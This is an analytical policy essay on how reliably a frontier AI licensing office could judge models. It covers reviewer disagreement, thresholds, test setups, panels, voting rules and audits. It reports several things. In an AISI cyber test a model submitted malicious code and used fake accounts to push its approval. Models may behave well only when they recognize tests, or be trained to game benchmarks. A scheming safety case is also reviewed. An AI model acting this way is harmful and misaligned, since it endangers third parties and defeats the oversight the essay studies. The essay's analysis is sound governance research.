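The developer and the reviewer would both approve the first model. The developer would also approve a more capable model, but the reviewer would refuse it, even though neither had changed their mind about alignment or safeguards. An office that had recorded only their decisions on the first model would have expected them to agree again.

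The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited is already getting harder to make. In the 2025 report, Anthropic described Opus 4 as unreliable on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, tests and information from Anthropic to judge this more confidently. As models improve, reviewers will have to rely more on evidence about alignment and safeguards, where METR and Anthropic agree least.

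Reviewers can also agree about one part of an argument but disagree about how it fits into the whole. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* agrees with Anthropic's assessment of the risk that misalignment could spread through Mythos's deployment while people are using it, but finds that the later sections, on overall risk, never mention that risk. A checklist that recorded agreement section by section would miss this criticism.

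### An estimate of 1.97 and a threshold of 2

Anthropic's safety policy also contains a numerical threshold, which should be easier to apply than the word "low". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic would meet the threshold if it observed or expected its AI capabilities to advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration.

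In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below the factor of 2 that the threshold requires. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, the company's central estimate was only slightly under 2 and it called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

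People who studied this evidence drew different conclusions:

- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
- Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the project and saw only public material, concluded in November that Anthropic had already crossed it.
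- Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said in an amended filing that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

These judgments cover slightly different dates, so they are an imperfect test of consistency. But part of the disagreement probably comes from the words "observe or expect". Two reviewers who accept the same estimate could still disagree about the threshold if one expects faster progress next year.

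METR's team had extensive access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most members concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but the team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. According to Brinsa, the main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

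The cause was also in dispute. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October, while Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. Kwa, another METR researcher, published his own analysis of Anthropic's researcher productivity figures and noted that others at METR disagreed.

If two reviewers' estimates scattered independently around 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3, they would fall on opposite sides of a threshold of 2 about half the time. If the threshold were 3, they would almost never do so. A numerical threshold therefore makes decisions consistent only when most models are well above or below it, and as developers improve their models, they will eventually reach it.

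Outsiders can't easily repeat METR's assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR wrote that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". A second team with the same access might have interpreted it differently, but nobody has published a comparison of two such teams.

### Two explanations for one test result

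The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic came closer to a double review after a cybersecurity test went wrong in July 2026. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to an unrelated developer's project and used fake accounts to press for the code's approval.

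AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on the same day in October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares them. The two teams used different methods, but both found that Mythos 5 behaved the most aggressively of the models they compared and that newer models behaved this way far less. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed to the decline. AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognized they were being tested.

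Both explanations could be partly true, and neither team claimed to be certain, but a license reviewer would still have to choose between them. A reviewer who accepted the first would count the results in favor of a newer model, while one who worried about the second would give them little weight or demand a more realistic test. Reading the results more carefully would not show which explanation was right, because both teams already agreed about how the models had behaved.

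METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed overall that the risk was very low, but feared that the model's ability to recognize tests had weakened the alignment evidence. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Until there are, reviewers may continue to differ in how much they discount good behavior in tests.

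### Grades for the same companies

Some organizations rate developers instead of individual models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index and averages the grades. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores companies' risk management. Both organizations published ratings in July 2025, with five companies in common.

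| Company | AI Safety Index | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 20% |
| xAI | D | 18% |
| Meta | D | 22% |

Both ratings put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, and neither gave any company a good rating. They differ on Meta, which SaferAI placed third and the index placed last, slightly behind xAI. The two ratings put eight of the ten possible pairs of companies in the same order. Part of the difference arises because the index covers a wider range of subjects, including current harms and information sharing.

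The averages in the index also don't show how far the panelists differed. Eight panelists who all gave a company a C would produce the same average as four who gave it a B and four who gave it a D. If a C were the pass mark for a license, the first group would agree unanimously to pass the company and the second would be split in half.

More recent grades barely separate the leading companies. The trade news site Forkast reports results from a 2026 index that appears to be the latest edition. On "existential safety", which covers controls against catastrophic harm, the panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+ each, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The experts could distinguish two groups of companies, much as grant reviewers can recognize a weak application. But a licensing office would often have to judge a model from one of the three companies with a D+.

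Researchers have also written rubrics to make such grades more uniform. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, proposes seven criteria with 21 indicators for judging developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks. Graders give a policy a letter from A to F on each criterion. One suggested method is a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, read one another's anonymous reasons and grade again. This would give consistency researchers the before-and-after grades they need, but no published study seems to have measured how often two graders using the rubric give the same letter.

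The nearest figure comes from the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023, for which a Stanford-led team scored ten AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 85% of the 1,000 answers. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.67. That is fairly high, but they still disagreed on about 15 answers per company, and the top two companies finished one point apart.

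Those two researchers were on the team that designed the questions, and they mostly had to check whether a company had published a fact. Two strangers deciding whether a safeguard was adequate would probably agree less often.

### How the test setup changes the score

Test scores depend on the model's instructions, tools and memory, the number of attempts it gets, and how much computing power it can use, even though they look more objective than grades. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on 10% of its attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will probably see it fail, while one who allows ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of seeing at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

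The test setup can change a model's score substantially. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). In another post that month, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. Astra therefore looks weaker than Fable when both use the standard setup, but not when Astra uses the adapted one.

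The standard setup gives a fairer comparison between models, while the adapted setup comes closer to what a determined user could achieve. A license reviewer who cares about misuse would want the adapted setup, but two reviewers might put different amounts of effort into adapting it and so report different abilities for the same model.

METR and Anthropic had a mild version of this disagreement over Opus 4. Anthropic reported that the model often made clear errors on tasks longer than tens of minutes. METR thought the model might reliably complete many hour-long software tasks with a much more expensive setup, such as taking a vote among 1,000 attempts. METR did not think this made the model dangerous, largely because such a setup would be impractical. With a cheaper setup or a stronger model, the same disagreement could decide a license application.

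Governments have begun to compare their testing methods. In November 2024, an international network of AI safety institutes ran its first joint exercise, in which experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A later exercise tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages, and both people and an AI system graded the answers. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the AI grader sometimes disagreed with the human graders. The participants concluded that they needed better translations and clearer instructions for human graders. A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents on cybersecurity, fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

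These exercises were meant to improve methods, so they don't show how often two institutes would reach different decisions about a model. In the multilingual exercise, the institutes divided the languages among themselves, which makes it hard to tell whether a low score came from the language or the tester. To measure consistency, two institutes would have to test the same model separately in the same language, choose their own setups and decide whether the model met a shared standard.

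### Choosing which results to show

A developer can also use the variation between tests to its advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

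Picking the best of many scores raises the result even if the versions are equally good. If chance gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 will be about 20 points above the true level on average. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, and the copies received scores 17 points apart. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said that any developer could submit models for testing. But the published scores would still be too high even if every company had the same opportunity.

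A developer applying for a license could commission several safety tests and submit only the most favorable. Two honest reviewers would then agree that the model looked safe because both had read the same selected result. This resembles a device maker searching for a lenient certifier, except that the developer chooses among tests, and the reviewers may never learn about the ones it left out.

Training can distort the evidence before anyone runs the official test. Cotra points out that when companies report results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught their models to game those benchmarks. A model might also recognize a test and behave differently during it, even if its developer didn't plan this. If only one reviewer designed a new, more realistic test, that reviewer might correctly refuse a model that all the others approved.

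## How reliable a frontier model license could be made

### Nine systems compared

The nine cases differ in almost everything that could affect agreement between reviewers. The table compares them, using the best-measured example of each.

| Case | Volume | Reviewers per decision | Standard | Control of the evidence | Deadline | Measured disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US patents | 527,000 applications a year | One, with a supervisor | Detailed law, judgment on obviousness | Applicant writes claims, examiner searches | About 19 hours each, two-week targets | At least 23% between two random examiners, partly because fields differ |
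| Drugs | 107 applications to both agencies in 2014–2016 | Team advises, one official signs (US) | Benefits outweigh risks | Company runs trials, FDA gets raw data | 6 or 10 months (US) | 9% on first decisions, 38% on early requests for special status |
| Third-party audits (Gujarat) | 473 plants | One auditor | Numerical limits | Auditor measures, plant pays | Three visits a year | Audits reported 29 points more compliance than repeat tests |
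| Peer review (NeurIPS 2021) | Over 9,000 papers | Three or more, plus a chair | Loose, with limited places | Authors | Conference date | 23% of papers |
| Asylum and disability | 974,000 immigration cases in fiscal 2026 | One judge or examiner | Legal tests that need judgment | Mostly the applicant | Court-wide targets | At least 83% between two extreme Miami judges, if their cases were alike; 23% of disability claims depended on the examiner |
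| Restaurant inspections | 11,000 businesses in King County | One inspector | Written code | Inspector sees the kitchen | End of the shift | 60% of joint visits, on at least one major item |
| China's AI filings | About 500 in ten months of 2026 | Provincial office, then national regulator | Published pass marks, broad definitions | Company tests, officials retest | None published | None published |
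| US reviews of AI in 2026 | Two known restrictions | Unknown | Secret | Company and government testers | 30 days in the voluntary framework | Too few cases |
| Experts on AI safety evidence | A handful of reviews | Small teams | Words such as "low", a few thresholds | Mostly the developer | Varies | No double review of a safety case |

The last column mixes several measures, so it can't be used to rank the nine systems. The correlation between reviewers' judgments is easier to compare across systems, because it doesn't depend on how many files pass. It was roughly 0.8 for full drug applications (if each agency approved nine in ten), 0.59 for NeurIPS committees, between 0.36 and 0.67 for drugs at an early stage, and about 0.2 for many single reviewers of health grants. Drug reviewers have specialist teams, detailed trial data, months to work and a long record of similar products. Any of these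 could explain why they agree more.

### What a frontier license would have in common with them

Only a few companies build frontier models, so a licensing office might receive 20 applications a year, mostly from the same companies. Each would describe a product with new abilities, and reviewers would have few similar products to compare it with. Developers would also press for a quick answer, because a rival could release a model first.

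Repeat applicants are partly an advantage. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug company's profits depend on future approvals, which gives it a strong reason to behave well in front of the regulator. An AI developer that hid a bad test result would likewise put its next license at risk. Carpenter and Ezell also suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with few firms. But reviewers may also want to please a company that could employ them, as patent examiners seem to.

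Severe errors would be rare, so the office would learn little from them. Even at the alarming rate of one disaster per hundred approvals, an office that approved 20 models a year would have a 37% chance of seeing no disaster in five years (0.99¹⁰⁰). It could not tell from its safety record whether a reform had halved the rate of disasters.

### How small numbers hide leniency

Low volume would also make it very hard to identify lenient reviewers from their approval rates. Suppose two equally lenient reviewers each decide ten applications, with a 70% chance of approving any file. By luck alone, the difference between their approval rates has a standard deviation of

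√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 10) ≈ 0.205

or about 20 percentage points. By the usual statistical convention, a difference counts as evidence only when it is about twice that size, or 40 points. Exact tests, which are better suited to such small samples, require about 50. One reviewer could therefore approve nine files and the other five without giving the office good grounds to call either of them lenient or strict.

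With 100 decisions each, the threshold falls to about 13 points. The office would need about 80 decisions from each reviewer to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between one who approves 80% of files and one who approves 60%. A reviewer who judged five applications a year would take 16 years to make that many.

Double review gives better evidence from each file, but it still takes more than a few files. If two panels judged the same 20 applications and disagreed on five, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. The office could learn more by comparing the panels' scores on each risk.

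### Larger panels and clearer standards

Averaging several reviewers' scores reduces noise. Suppose a share r of the variation in a reviewer's scores comes from reactions that all reviewers have in common, and the remaining 1 − r is personal. Two reviewers' scores then have correlation r. When k independent reviewers average their scores, the common part stays the same and the personal part shrinks to (1 − r)/k. The correlation between two such panels is

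r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, the correlation between panels of three is 1.5/2 = 0.75. The next table uses the model of disagreement from the first section.

| Reviewers per panel | r between single reviewers | Correlation between panels | Files in dispute, half pass | Files in dispute, nine in ten pass | Refusals another panel would have approved, nine in ten pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
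| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 33% | 14% | 68% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 23% | 10% | 49% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 19% | 8% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 25% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 16% | 7% | 35% |

Going from one reviewer to three helps more than going from three to five. A clearer standard could help almost as much as adding those first two reviewers. If better definitions raised r from 0.5 to 0.7, a single reviewer would be nearly as consistent as a panel of three using the vaguer standard, and would need only a third of the reviewer time.

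These figures assume that panel members work independently. The NeurIPS committees, whose members could read one another's comments, agreed less than the formula predicts.

Enlarging a panel also can't remove errors that all its members share. Suppose that, of r = 0.5, 0.4 comes from the model's true risk and 0.1 from a mistake every reviewer makes, such as trusting a flawed test. As the panel grows, its correlation with other panels approaches 1, but its correlation with the true risk never exceeds √(0.4/0.5), or about 0.89. If half of all files passed, two very large panels would almost always agree, but each would be wrong about 15% of the time.

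### Choosing a voting rule

A panel that votes also needs a rule for combining its members' verdicts. The table assumes that each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, whether the model is safe or dangerous, and that their errors are independent. The last two columns show the results if one member of the first panel always approves, perhaps to please the applicant, or always refuses.

| Rule | False approvals | False refusals | False approvals if one member always approves | False refusals if one member always refuses |
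|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 19% | 19% |
| Approval only if all three agree | 0.1% | 27.1% | 1% | 100% |
| Three reviewers, with a new panel of three after a split | 0.9% | 0.9% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Under the last rule, the first panel's decision stands if it is unanimous, and if it splits, three new reviewers decide by majority. This is as accurate as a majority of five but uses only 3.8 reviewers on average, because the first panel settles most cases. A biased reviewer can force a second review but can't decide the outcome alone.

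Requiring unanimity would prevent more false approvals than the new-panel rule, but if 5% of applications concerned dangerous models, it would also refuse about 660 additional safe models for each additional dangerous one it stopped. A legislature that feared a pandemic might accept this, especially since a refused developer can add safeguards and reapply. Developers would also learn to design their applications for the most cautious person likely to be on the panel.

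Every voting rule is less reliable when reviewers make the same errors. If all reviewers missed the same 5% of dangerous models, and unrelated errors brought each reviewer's total error rate to 10%, a unanimity rule would still approve about 5% of dangerous models, some 50 times the figure in the table. Adding reviewers would not lower that rate, but a different kind of test might.

### An outside review of a real safety case

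License reviewers would probably read safety cases, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the methods for constructing them for frontier AI as still at an early stage. Developers now often judge their own safety cases. Under Google DeepMind's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), "the appropriate governance function" makes the decision before an external release.

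*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind had argued that the model lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its own situation. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. They first read the case separately, then looked for ways the conclusion could be false and wrote three counterarguments.

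The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's test tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked these abilities in real use. They also challenged the assumption that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024, for example, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any deception.

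Much of the difficulty came from missing definitions. The safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers adopted their own threshold, based on figures such as $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths. The safety case also did not specify whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Two reviewers who interpreted these terms differently could make opposite decisions even if they agreed on all the evidence.

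DeepMind may have intended the document as research, and the reviewers had little contact with the company, so it may have had answers it did not publish. Still, the reviewers noticed many of the gaps on first reading. A licensing office could check for these gaps and, as the reviewers suggest, return an incomplete application before a panel spends months on it.

Numerical estimates would not necessarily make reviewers agree more. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a seven-part fragment of an argument about cyberattacks. If the parts are independent and all of them must hold, a reviewer needs 99.3% confidence in each part to be 95% confident in the whole (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). Small disagreements about the parts therefore become larger disagreements about the whole. A reviewer who was 99% sure of each part would be 93% sure of the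 whole, while one who was 95% sure of each would be only 70% sure. An argument that supports its conclusion in several separate ways would be less fragile.

The same researchers proposed using AI models as the experts in a Delphi exercise to make the probability estimates easier to reproduce. But models with similar training could make the same mistake, so reproducible estimates might still be wrong.

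### Who chooses and pays the assessors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies. First-level audits take a few weeks or months, rely heavily on what the company tells the auditors, and cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000. At the second level, auditors spend months gathering direct evidence, which costs around $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year and are not yet feasible. The highest would use several independently selected teams, partly to detect deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues stress that these cost estimates are very uncertain.

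If three teams each did a second-level audit for 20 applications a year, the total cost would be at least $60 million. Companies that spend billions of dollars a year on AI could afford that. Qualified people would be harder to find, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. If each team put in as much work as the DeepMind reviewers did, one round for every application would take 20 people a full year. Audits with access to internal data would take more work.

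Results from the Gujarat experiment support paying assessors from a central fund and assigning them at random, although the experiment did not test either change alone. In other industries, auditors' independence comes into question when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An assessor paid equally by three AI developers, its only clients, would get a third of its fees from each. The licensing office could avoid this dependence by charging developers a levy and paying assessors from a fund it controls. Brundage and colleagues also suggest payment by insurers, who would lose money if they underestimated a risk. But an insurer loses no more than the policy limit, so it may give too little weight to a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed that limit. There is little evidence on which alternative works best.

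If developers couldn't choose their assessors, they would have more reason to influence who qualifies, or to offer assessors consulting work and jobs. With six qualified teams and three on each panel, every team would review half of all applications, so winning over one team would be worthwhile. The office could require assessors to disclose other income, wait before joining a developer, and avoid consulting for applicants.

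Lawmakers may resist requiring three assessors, since several have hesitated to require even one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study, notes that New York and California dropped mandatory third-party evaluation from the final text of their frontier AI laws, while Illinois kept it.

### Time, checklists and appeals

If the six DeepMind reviewers had worked full-time, they would have needed about three weeks. That would fit within the 30 days in the 2026 executive order but leave little time for a second round or repeat tests. Given the evidence on hurried patent and drug reviews, the office should be able to extend the deadline. But longer reviews would delay useful models, and developers would respond by submitting huge files or pressing for exceptions.

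Some of the review could begin before training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that developers notify the government before they train a frontier model, and that regulators might later require a safety case for the training run. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also favors a safety case before development begins. The developer and the office could then agree on definitions, tests and failing scores before either knew the results. Reviewers would, however, spend time on models that are never released. Developers might also keep their early plans vague, so the office would need to compare the finished model with the plan and restart the review after a major change.

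King County's checklist had no appreciable effect on inspectors, but a licensing office could easily use one to find missing items, such as a definition of severe harm or the exact version tested. Developers would supply every listed item, though some items would meet the requirement only in form. Developers might also train their models on the test questions. Brundage and colleagues recommend that developers promise not to, and that auditors consider hiding identifiable text in their test sets so that they can later detect whether a model was trained on those sets.

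Appeals give refused developers a remedy but don't reliably make reviewers more consistent, as the immigration and patent boards show. Under the new-panel rule, split decisions would get a second review even if nobody appealed, so a public advocate would need to challenge only unanimous approvals. Appeals would need a deadline, because a developer might otherwise abandon a good case to avoid the delay. The U.S. House draft of the FRONTIER Act sets a 30-day deadline for hearings on provisional emergency orders.

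### Blind double review and published reasons

Large agencies can have a second panel judge a random sample of applications without knowing the first panel's verdict, but a licensing office with 20 applications a year would get only four comparisons from a one-in-five sample. It could instead have a second panel judge every application in its first few years, which would take roughly twice as many assessors, and use the results to decide how large its panels should be. An outside body would have to run the program to avoid the conflict of interest at the veterans' board.

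A developer that failed the first review and passed the second would mention this in court, so the law should specify in advance what happens when the panels disagree. Requiring only one approval would favor the applicant, while requiring both would lead to more false refusals. Sending the case to a third panel would favor neither side.

Publishing the reasons for each decision would make decisions easier to compare, but reviewers would need time to write them, and the office would have to remove trade secrets. Developers would write their next applications to match the published reasons, which would help if they learned that a test was missing but do harm if they were rewarded for using a particular phrase. Reviewers who feared lawsuits might also write bland explanations, so the office should keep their original notes.

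### A combined design

These measures would work best in a particular order:

1. Before the main tests, the developer and the office agree in writing on the definition of severe harm, the version to be licensed, the tests and the scores that count as failures.
2. The office checks the application for missing items and starts the clock when it is complete.
3. It draws three teams at random from those with the right expertise and no ties to the applicant, and pays them from the levy.
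4. Each team rates the main risks separately and records its verdict before seeing the others'. At least one team repeats the most important tests with its own setup.
5. Unanimous verdicts settle the case. After a split, three new teams receive any factual errors that the first panel found, but not its verdicts, and decide by majority.
6. The office publishes the reasons, and an outside body arranges blind second reviews of approvals as well as refusals.

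The panel table gives a rough idea of how consistent this design could be. If nine in ten applications passed and the agreed definitions raised r to 0.7, two panels of three would disagree on about 7% of applications, and a second panel would have approved about a third of the models that the first refused. If r stayed at 0.5, they would disagree on 10%, and the second panel would have approved about half of those refused. The new-panel rule should improve on both figures. But 0.7 is probably optimistic, since it is slightly above the highest estimate for the two drug agencies' judgments of early evidence. Nobody has tried the whole design, and these figures don't account for mistakes shared by all the teams, which would make it less accurate.

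### When everyone follows the same wrong rule

The main objection to making reviewers more alike is that they can all make the same mistake. If the agreed test misses a danger, every panel will miss it. Varied reviewers might catch it, and the office would at least learn from their disagreement that something was unclear. If a uniform rule is too strict, every panel will refuse the same harmless models, and nobody will learn that they were harmless.

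Random disagreement is a poor safeguard, however. Suppose ten developers apply with equally dangerous models. If a different reviewer judges each application, and each independently has a 10% chance of being fooled, the chance that at least one model gets through is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If all reviewers instead follow one rule that has a 10% chance of being wrong, they have a 10% chance of approving all ten models and otherwise approve none. The expected number of false approvals is one in both cases, but the uniform rule is much safer if a single release could cause a catastrophe.

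That advantage disappears if developers discover the flaw and design their models to exploit it, because the rule's chance of being wrong then rises well above 10%. It also matters less when the harm grows with the number of models released. The office could reduce both problems by keeping the legal standard and voting rule uniform while letting each team choose some of its own tests. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to follow a standard process but remain free to choose their methods.

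Varied tests would make the teams' results differ more, so an office that judged itself only by its rate of agreement would be tempted to standardize the tests. The office could check for shared mistakes by occasionally giving panels a model with a flaw that it knew about and the teams didn't. If all three teams approved the model, the office would know that their test methods needed to change.
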